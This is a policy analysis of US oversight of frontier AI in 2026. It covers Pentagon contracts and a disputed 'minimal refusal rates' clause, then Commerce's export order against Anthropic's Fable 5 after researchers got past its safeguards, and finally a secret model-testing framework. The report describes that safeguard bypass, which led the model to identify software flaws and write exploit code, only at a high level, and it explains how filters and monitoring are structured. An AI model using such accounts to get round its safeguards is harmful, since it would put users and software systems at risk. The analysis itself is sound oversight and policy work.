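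The classified networks are for more dangerous work. The agreements of May 2026 cover Impact Level 6 and 7 networks, where the department wants frontier models to "augment warfighter decision-making", as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Hosting the models on those networks would be enough to satisfy that description. But Biddle found that in the contracts of July 2025, all four companies had agreed to the "iterative refinement" of their models for areas including intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

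The best-documented military model is Claude Gov, which Anthropic built for classified work before its dispute with the department. When Anthropic announced the model in June 2025, it advertised that Claude Gov refused less often when given classified material and said it had undergone the same safety testing as the company's other models. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a post by the commentator thezvi (2026), adds that the model still refused some requests and that separate filters could block others or flag them for later review. The post also claims that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries, but this is probably wrong, since the California case showed that the company could not see the Pentagon's queries.

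OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) states that the company's safeguards on the classified network include filters it runs and can update itself, and that it does not supply "guardrails off" models. If so, the department can't quietly change the models by itself. Biddle found that the February contract has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of its text. The released papers for Google and xAI contain no such section, though their contracts for the classified network may have one.

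### Training on classified data

Until 2026 the Pentagon's language models could read classified documents but not learn from them. The department now plans to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, relaying a report in *MIT Technology Review*. A company would put a copy of its model in an accredited data centre, where it would be trained on the classified data. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Officials plan to train models on unclassified data first, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well they perform.

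The military has good reasons to want its own versions of commercial AI models. Surveillance reports and battlefield assessments use terms and formats that rarely appear in a commercial model's training data, and a model trained on thousands of these documents might interpret a new one much better.

But training makes secrets harder to control. If the department only includes a document in a model's prompt, it can restrict the document to people who are cleared for it. Once the department trains a model on the document, any user might be able to extract the contents. Suppose the department trains one model on reports from two secret programmes, and an analyst has clearance for only one. The analyst might learn about the other by asking ordinary questions. The department could train a separate model for each programme, but it would then have more versions to test.

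The developer's old tests would also be a less reliable guide to the model's abilities. A commercial model might give useless advice on attacking a certain radar because its training data did not cover that radar, but excellent advice after training on intelligence reports. The training would be intended to add this ability, but the ability would not be described in the public safety report.

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

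A refusal rate is the share of requests of a given kind that a model declines to carry out. A contract document made public in September 2026 described OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), the document was among those the news site had sued for. The site had requested only final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft.

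The phrase appeared in a contract update numbered P00003, in a list of what OpenAI had to deliver. One item was the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models", which the update defined as models for national security uses with minimal refusal rates. A separate paper that OpenAI and the government both signed on 6 February showed that OpenAI had agreed to a version of P00003 that day. The dispute is about whether that version contained the phrase.

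OpenAI said it did not. According to the company, the department had proposed the language in an earlier draft but agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it.

The government's account changed several times. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed and executed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the site to disregard this because the department needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested the document might be a draft but said he wasn't sure what it was. Days later the lawyer said it was not the final version and the correct one would follow, without giving a date. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

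The matter was still unresolved when TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* covered it in mid-September, and the final text of P00003 doesn't appear to have been released since. OpenAI signed a later update for the classified network on 27 February. That update has the same heading about mission models, but the government redacted everything under it.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible. Agencies sometimes release the wrong file, and the company said publicly in February that it was unwilling to remove key safeguards to improve performance on national security work. But the first confirmation came from the government's lawyer, and publishing the signed page would settle the question. The spokesman's word "active" does not rule out an earlier contract that a newer one has replaced, although OpenAI's denial also covers earlier contracts. On either account, the department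 asked for a model that rarely refuses, since OpenAI attributes the wording to the department.

### What a lower refusal rate means

Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant few safeguards or none. That is possible, but the phrase doesn't specify how often a model refuses or what kinds of request it covers.

Suppose a developer tests its public model with 1,000 requests that it considers harmful. The model answers 50 and refuses the rest. After the developer modifies it for the military, the model answers 700 of them, fourteen times as many.

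The public safety report might have concluded that the model refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests, which is false for the military version. It might also have concluded that a casual user is unlikely to get harmful help. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, a user who tries three times has a 14 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer from the public model, and a 97 per cent chance from the military version.

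Even the report's conclusion about the filters would need another look. If a filter catches 90 per cent of harmful answers, it lets through 5 of the public model's 50 but 70 of the modified model's 700. The modified product would therefore give users far more harmful answers, even though the filter works as well as before.

Other conclusions might still hold. Developers often test dangerous abilities on a version of the model that does not refuse, to find out the worst it could do. If such a test showed that the model was no real help to someone making a biological weapon, new instructions or looser filters would not change that result much, but fine-tuning might, especially on technical material the original model had never seen.

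Losing some refusals would also be harmless or even useful. A public chatbot should be cautious when a stranger asks for help choosing targets for an air strike, and The Intercept found that ChatGPT refused such a request, but choosing targets may be a military planner's job. Analysts also need to translate captured bomb-making instructions and study hostile software. A refusal in the middle of an operation can be dangerous, as the D.C. Circuit's majority feared.

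The overall rate does not show whether the modified model dropped the right refusals. Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 requests are for work the military may lawfully do, and that the other 300 are for help that no user should get, such as tracking a former partner. Two quite different models could then have the same total:

| Kind of request | Requests | Public model refuses | Military model A refuses | Military model B refuses |
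|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful military work | 700 | 660 | 10 | 210 |
| Help that no user should get | 300 | 290 | 290 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 300 | 300 |

Model A does nearly all the military work and is as strict as the public model about everything else. Model B still refuses almost a third of the military work but would help with 210 of the improper requests. Model A is better for both the armed forces and everyone else. A department with nothing to hide would therefore have reason to publish the breakdown, at least in broad categories.

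Model A could still do harm by giving an authorised user bad advice. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warns that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested and that errors could lead forces to mistake civilians for targets. A refusal sometimes prevents such an error by accident. If the department removes the refusal, it should test how accurate the answers are.

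### Federal rules that the executive enforces on itself

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version, which OpenAI's contract cites, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and, for certain weapons, review by senior officials before development and again before use. It does not cover cyber tools or systems that are not weapons. A language model that ranks targets for a human planner could fall outside it, even if the planner nearly always accepts the ranking. The department enforces the directive itself, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

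OpenAI argues that its contract keeps today's rules in force even if the department later changes them. The published wording only partly supports this. It gives the date of the directive, but it bars the model from directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", without tying that requirement to a date. If the department dropped a requirement for human control, it could argue that the limit no longer applied.

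Secretary Hegseth pushed for fewer restrictions in his AI strategy memo of January 2026. Besides the "any lawful use" clause, it includes an instruction to buy models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", as quoted by longform.social. A usage policy is a company's written rules for customers, so the instruction does not directly require a model that refuses less, but it gives officials a reason to ask for one. The memo also sets a goal of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release, which would leave little time to test a modified version. ChatGPT Mil took more than six months, so deployment may be slower in practice.

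Hegseth also set up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, which include much of the department's own AI policy.

In October 2024, the Biden White House set stricter rules for the whole national security system in a framework published with a national security memorandum. The framework banned some uses of AI, such as removing human control over a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and required risk assessments and testing before other high-impact uses. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025 and ordered a review of actions taken under it. This did not automatically cancel the memorandum, but the framework may no longer have much force. It never gave outsiders a right to enforce it in court, and agencies could exempt themselves from its minimum practices.

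The budget office's AI memo of April 2025, M-25-21, requires civilian agencies and the Pentagon to test high-impact AI before use and monitor it afterwards, but it excludes AI that forms part of a national security system. Under federal law, that category includes classified systems and those used for intelligence or military command, but not those used for routine administration such as payroll and logistics. The memo may therefore cover some work on GenAI.mil, though much of that work, such as filling in travel forms, is not high-impact. The department's own chief AI officer can also waive the testing rules if they report it to the budget office. Because of the exclusion, the rules are least likely to apply on the classified networks, where mistakes could do the most harm.

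### California and New York

Officials who do not work for the president enforce state laws. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. California's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for each violation.

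A military version that a company had fine-tuned might well count as substantially modified. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, and a company may redact its reports to protect national security. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a secrecy clause might prevent publication.

California has even less power over a model that the Pentagon modifies itself. A state generally cannot regulate the federal government unless Congress clearly consents, which is why Ohio could not fine the Energy Department over Fernald. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also places its duties on large developers and is subject to the same constitutional limit.

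These laws could still help indirectly, because they oblige companies to report on the public models that military versions usually start from. Outsiders would learn the most from these reports when the military version is a hosted model, and the least when the department has trained it on secret data.

### Inspectors general and Congress

The Pentagon's inspector general can audit an AI programme, see classified records and report to Congress. An audit could compare a military model's test results with the developer's and find out who approved any differences. But the inspector general can only recommend changes, and the secretary of defence can stop an audit on certain national security grounds, although Congress must be told. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general along with more than a dozen others. The dismissals may make their successors more cautious.

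Congress can do more, because it can make rules that the department cannot waive and can refuse to pay for a programme. It already requires the department to tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, and to report each year on the autonomous weapons it approves. In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress also told the department to create a team to develop a common method for assessing its AI models. A common method should make results easier to compare, but the team is part of the department whose models it assesses.

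Public records requests are a poor substitute for classified reports to legislators. When 404 Media requested papers about a generative AI contract at the Air Force Research Laboratory, the laboratory returned many pages that were completely redacted. A classified report could show members of the defence committees a modified model's refusals by category and the results of tests of its accuracy.

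OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such a law would matter most for open models that the Pentagon runs and retrains itself. OpenAI can withdraw its service if it thinks the Pentagon has broken their agreement, but the developer of an open model can't take back a copy the Pentagon already has.

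## The US order against Anthropic's models and the unpublished testing framework

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its customers were foreign, so it switched both models off worldwide. The order therefore affected everyone who used them, whereas a change the Pentagon makes to a model affects only the Pentagon's own users. Ten days before the department's order, President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any plan to license AI models.

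### A voluntary framework and a compulsory order

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Developers would also help officials choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones counted as "covered frontier models".

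The disclaimer about licensing applied only to the section of the order that created the framework, and another clause preserved every power that agencies already had under other laws. Those included Commerce's export powers, which it used on 12 June.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order on voluntary access |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
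| 12 June | Commerce restricts both models; Anthropic switches them off worldwide |
| 26 June | Commerce lets approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group only |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 |
| Early August | Officials finish the testing framework and tell companies they will not publish it |
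| 30 October | The government refuses to release any of the framework in a lawsuit |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos has fewer and is available only to partners who defend computer systems. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's analysis, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). News Times (2026) reported from a copy of the letter that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties for noncompliance.

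Lutnick eased the restriction in two further letters. On 26 June he allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, after Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releases and report malicious activity. He said Commerce might reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. He didn't specify what would count as a breach, and offered no hearing or appeal.

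Meanwhile, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed but said such a process should not become the long-term default (RANE, 2026). Altman called the limited launch "bad news" in a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

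### How export law reached a chatbot

An export control is a rule that requires a company to get a government licence before it passes a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Commerce applied one to Anthropic's models as follows:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce control civilian technology that has military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations.
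2. BIS usually controls items by publishing a list of them. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation.
3. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.
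4. Lutnick's letter therefore covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in its US offices.

BIS had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the power as familiar but this use of it as broader than any before.

The main legal doubt is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model. Suppose an engineer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question. A server in the United States runs the model and sends the text of the answer back to her, but the model's weights stay on the server.

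According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

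The deemed-export rule is also a poor fit, because it applies only when a company "releases" technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. The rule also doesn't cover object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, although a patient engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it.

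Commerce's best reply is that access to a model allows distillation, in which a rival asks the model a vast number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers let a competitor copy part of the model, access gradually transfers the technology. But the same could be said of object code, and BIS does not treat that as a release.

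The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested a narrower theory in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Under this theory, an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained, for example, information someone needed to build a hacking tool. This is closer to what officials feared. But Lutnick required a licence for the models themselves, not for dangerous answers, so Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop those answers.

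The letter's restrictions were also much broader than the danger it named. According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, but he also cut off Canadians and Germans. Commerce could argue that a Chinese agent can easily pose as a Canadian customer. That is true, but the same argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost any sensitive online service.

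Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left a court little time to decide. Anthropic did not sue, although it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over the supply-chain risk designation. The law firm HSF Kramer suggests that a company may get faster and better results by negotiating than by suing. If other companies choose to negotiate, the question of whether Commerce exceeded its powers could stay unresolved for years.

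### Two accounts of the safeguard failure

Both sides agree that researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to make the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the administration's version of events. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that users could get a working cyber weapon out of Fable. He said the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted by IAPP, the privacy professionals' association.

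Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own risk evaluation, not on a phone call. According to S&P Global (2026), he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

Anthropic replied on the day of the order that the flaws were minor and already known. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It later tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration.

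Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play down the problem, but rivals could repeat much of its comparison because the other models were already in public use. About 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the White House to lift the restrictions. Anthropic also said that Commerce's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

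Even so, the comparison with weaker models doesn't fully resolve the government's concern. Only the safeguards prevent Fable's users from using Mythos's hacking skills. A small flaw in them might help an attacker find a larger one, and officials with a few hours to decide could not know how serious this one was. Anthropic itself had warned that someone would probably one day find a way to bypass any model's safeguards completely.

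This uncertainty would justify a pause of a few days more easily than an order "until further notice". The order did have some effect on safety. Anthropic worked with the government to train a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. If the company is right about how little the technique could do, its customers lost the model for 18 days and safety improved only slightly.

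### Did the government single Anthropic out?

OpenAI's treatment partly supports critics who accuse the government of selective enforcement. If Anthropic's tests are right, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could already do what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do, yet Commerce did not restrict it. Rozenshtein cited reports in mid-June that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. But GPT-5.5 had no Mythos-like abilities for its safeguards to block, so officials could reasonably have worried less about flaws in those safeguards.

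Commerce published no standard, so nobody outside the government could check whether Fable 5 had failed a test that its competitors passed. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick said publicly that the government lifted the controls because it had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. An engineer could not test a model for alignment in that sense. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) also noted that the government had produced no report of an expert-led evaluation.

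The feud with the Pentagon makes the charge more plausible. After the order, Hegseth wrote that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out of its building. Commentators quickly linked the feud to the order, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes one who suspected that officials were not seriously frightened by the model. Hegseth's remark is evidence of ill will in the cabinet, but Lutnick runs the Commerce Department, and that ill will may or may not have influenced him.

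Other facts point away from a vendetta. The warning came from Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little to gain from a shutdown. Commerce also lifted the controls within three weeks, whereas officials who wanted to hurt the company could have let the talks drag on. The order hurt the government too, because the NSA's security testers lost access to Mythos, according to an official's account relayed by Defense One (2026).

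The treatment of OpenAI is the most useful comparison:

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government acted | Three days after release | Before release |
| Form | A legal order with penalties | A request |
| Who kept access | Nobody | A small approved group |
| Time until the government cleared a general release | 18 days | About 12 days |
| Reason given | Risk of foreign military use, after a report of a bypass | General security concerns |

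Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the request to OpenAI as showing that Anthropic was not the only target. The request is good evidence of this, because the administration was on much better terms with OpenAI and still made it wait. It isn't conclusive, since officials made the request after two weeks of accusations of bias, and OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that disagreed. OpenAI's users also didn't lose a product they already relied on.

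The public evidence fits a hurried reaction to Amazon's warning at least as well as a plan to punish Anthropic. The feud could still have affected officials' patience, and they might have given a friendlier company the weekend to fix the problem. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had evaluated every model against the same standard, when it had first raised its concern with Anthropic, and whether it had asked for a voluntary fix before issuing the order. The answers would help settle why officials acted as they did, and the members offered to hear them in a classified meeting if necessary.

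### The framework that only some companies have seen

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the beginning of August. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), they told the largest developers that they would review new models to make sure nobody could use them to make biological weapons, break into classified systems or disrupt the networks that control nuclear weapons. Trump's order had mentioned only cyber capabilities, so the scope of the reviews had evidently expanded before the public could read the rules.

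The administration then told a few companies that it would not publish the framework. According to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, people in the industry worried that firms outside the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew little about. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explains that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or disclose who took part. Altman did say that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive".

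Kessler's testimony also made the framework look less voluntary. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer therefore has to weigh a review of up to 30 days against the risk of having its model restricted after launch, when customers already depend on it. Most would choose the review, even if they thought the government could not legally require it.

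CAISI, a civilian unit that used to publish assessments of AI models, might have given outsiders some independent evidence. But in June, officials told it to stop while they carried out the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found that in May, Commerce also deleted a web page about CAISI's new testing agreements with the three companies within a week of announcing them. So the public learned what CAISI thought of Fable's safeguards from Anthropic, the company under restriction.

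The campaign group Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. A White House spokesperson defended keeping even the unclassified parts private, saying "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (TechRadar, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The group narrowed its request in a joint filing with the government two weeks later, but on 30 October the government refused to release anything. The refusal became public in early November.

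The government found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of them. The framework is seven pages long. Another 28 records are messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners who could use a model early. The government argued that these names came from the companies' confidential customer lists. It cited a draft executive order as the framework's legal basis, and withheld that too.

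Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A company that knew the exact cyber tests could train its model to pass them, and a list of organisations with early access would be useful to spies. But it is hard to believe that officials could not safely release even one sentence of a seven-page document on voluntary cooperation. They could at least have published the steps in a review and the name of the official who makes the final decision.

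A September 2026 agreement on audits and security was also voluntary, so it did not settle who would enforce it if a company or the government lost interest.

The missing rules matter more because the NSA has a conflict of interest. Its director decides which models the framework covers. Three days after signing the order, Trump told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The NSA may therefore want to use a model for the same capabilities that lead it to judge the model dangerous.

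The same conflict would arise if a company's model found weaknesses in widely used encryption. The NSA protects American codes and breaks foreign ones. If it privately asked the company to pause such research, it could want time for engineers to fix the weaknesses or time to exploit them before anyone else did. Outsiders who saw only the request couldn't tell which. A pause might also achieve little, because researchers in other countries could find the same weaknesses.

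### How secrecy makes a correct decision look biased

A government can make the right decision about a dangerous model and still lose credibility if it hides its reasons. Suppose half of all new models are dangerous, and outsiders think their government is equally likely to be fair or biased. A fair government would restrict only dangerous models, while a biased one would restrict every model from a company it dislikes and none from companies it favours.

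Outsiders can then use Bayes' rule to update their opinion. After a secret restriction on a disliked company, the chance that the government is fair is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The same calculation for other cases gives:

| What outsiders see | How often a fair government would produce it | How often a biased one would | Chance that the government is fair |
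|---|---|---|---|
| A restriction on a disliked company, with no reasons | 50% | 100% | One in three |
| The same restriction, with proof that the model was dangerous | 50% | 50% | One in two |
| A restriction on a friendly company | 50% | Never | Certain |

In the first case, the model may really have been dangerous, but outsiders trust the government less than before. Publishing the proof prevents this loss of trust but does not add any, because a biased government would also be right half the time by luck. Only the restriction on a friend gives outsiders a reason to trust the government more.

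Real governments are less extreme, and a biased one might briefly restrict a company it favours to appear impartial. The delay to GPT-5.6 is therefore some evidence against bias, but it falls far short of the certainty in the last row.

Foreign customers have the most reason to make this kind of calculation, since they can lose access overnight and can't vote for the government that cuts them off. After the shutdown, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying too much on certain models, as quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. A White House spokesman answered that the administration was working with the industry on security concerns that also affected allies. The damage may be limited for now, because no other country can match American computing power. But a bank in Toronto has to plan differently for a shutdown caused by a security flaw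 than for one caused by a dispute in Washington, and the bank couldn't tell from the June letter which was more likely.

### What published criteria and judicial review would change

Anthropic and many of its critics agree that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, and the disagreement is mostly about procedure. In its statement of 12 June, the company asked for this power to rest on a statute and a fair, transparent process. Even the Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly opposed to the administration, accepted that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

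Published criteria would let a developer find out before launch whether its safeguards were good enough. They would also let outsiders compare the treatment of different companies. After the shutdown, Anthropic began drafting a scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It asks four questions:

- How far does the bypass take a user beyond what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
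- How much work does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily could somebody else find it?

If Anthropic's account is right, Amazon's technique would have scored very low on the first question. A government using this scale could still have ordered a shutdown, but it would have had to explain which score it disputed. The companies writing the scale would also be subject to it, which is a good reason for CAISI or another public body to set the thresholds.

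Kessler told Congress that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". He has a point. A fixed threshold could soon be out of date because AI improves so quickly, and a developer could aim to stay just below it. Officials could reduce both problems by revising the criteria every few months and keeping the test questions secret.

Courts can do little about the present arrangement, because Trump's order gives nobody an enforceable right and a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge. Courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system if the administration tried to impose one without a law behind it, according to an analysis of the order in Just Security. The government may therefore get much of the control of a licensing system without facing lawsuits over it.

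Congress could let officials suspend a model immediately but require them to justify the suspension to a judge within about ten days, in a closed hearing if the evidence was secret. The Fable 5 order lasted 18 days, so it would have come before a judge. Judges often defer to the government on security, as the D.C. Circuit did in Anthropic's other case. But the California lawsuit revealed that the Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo written after the decision, and Commerce has not had to produce even a memo like that about Fable.

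Other departments could also check a decision before it takes effect. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but Kessler said that "is informed" letters don't need their approval. Requiring their approval might have slowed Commerce down and brought in more technical expertise. But it would also have given the Pentagon a say while it was fighting Anthropic in court.

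## National champions and government shares in AI companies

The Commerce Department, which restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, also promotes American AI abroad. On 15 November The Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would soon name Anthropic and more than two dozen other companies "national champions". Officials and companies have also discussed giving the government shares in the leading developers. Both plans would give the government a greater interest in the companies' success, and so more reason to regulate them leniently.

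### What the champion label brings

*Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’* (Stan, 2026), citing the Journal, reports that the government would combine American chips, models and other products into packages that foreign buyers could choose over Chinese ones. This closely matches the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025. Under that programme, companies form a consortium that can supply everything a customer needs, from data-centre hardware to finished applications. The Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* page lists the same benefits for selected consortia as those reported for the champions: lobbying abroad, faster processing of export licences and priority access to federal financing. Officials may still refuse a selected consortium a licence or a loan, according to the department's *American AI Exports Program;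 Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (International Trade Administration, 2026).

Companies had submitted 78 applications by the deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce announced the first 33 consortia on 16 November. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* counts 19 lead companies among them. But three days later, Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) still described the naming of national champions as a future event. The Journal's sources may have meant the 33 consortia, since the timing and the benefits fit. By early December the administration had apparently published no list of American companies under the name "national champions".

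In the programme's rules, a "National Champion Enterprise" is instead a foreign company that supplies the AI models or most of the hardware in a package for its own country. Commerce allows this only in exceptional cases.

Commerce selects any package it considers in the national interest. It has no fixed scoring formula and may weigh its criteria differently between proposals. This is reasonable for trade policy, because officials can't easily score a package for Kenya against one for Japan. But a company that Commerce leaves out can't tell whether its proposal was weak or a cabinet member was hostile to it.

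Licensing can be faster without being laxer, but an official who wants to refuse a licence for a selected package has to tell Lutnick that something he declared to be in the national interest is too dangerous to export. In Konisky and Teodoro's model, this would make it harder for the regulator to refuse. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same difficulty when it judged reactors it was trying to get built.

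The label would not have protected Anthropic from the rest of the government. The Pentagon was still barring the company from defence work when the Journal's report appeared, and in June Trump had told Axios (2026) that he had come to see Anthropic as a national security threat. The plan was not necessarily inconsistent, since Commerce may want allies to buy Claude while the Pentagon wants a supplier that sets no conditions. But a foreign government deciding whether to buy Claude would have to consider that Anthropic had switched off its best models five months earlier because of an order from the same department that was now recommending them.

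### Proposals for public ownership

Intel is the model for government ownership. The US government's stake of about 9.9 per cent came without a board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. No frontier developer has a comparable deal.

Altman suggested to Trump in early 2025 that the government take shares in OpenAI, according to NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*. The Miami Herald described a version in which several AI companies would donate shares to start a public fund. Reports in July 2026 put OpenAI's offer at 5 per cent. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that when *TIME* asked Trump in late September why the government didn't take shares in the leading laboratories, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that."

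Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the top AI companies, which they would pay in stock, while people in the industry discussed government stakes of 1 to 5 per cent, as Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported.

| Company | Government's share | How it would get the shares | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | About 9.9% | Investment of $8.9 billion | Agreed in 2025 |
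| OpenAI | 5% | Gift from the company | Discussed only |
| Anthropic | Not specified | Not specified | Trump "might"; in July both sides denied any talks |
| Nvidia | Not specified | Not specified | Trump has considered it but not raised it |
| Top AI companies (Sanders) | 50% | One-time tax paid in stock | Proposal only |

The Nvidia entry comes from TASS's *Trump says US could acquire stake in Nvidia*, which reports on a *New York Post* interview from late November.

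Some critics think government stakes in AI companies would be a bad deal for the public. Fortune (2026) called a stake in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". This argument is stronger against buying shares than against accepting them as a gift. But with a gift, the government would be taking something worth billions from a company it regulates. Even if OpenAI only wants to improve the industry's image, officials might feel they owed it something.

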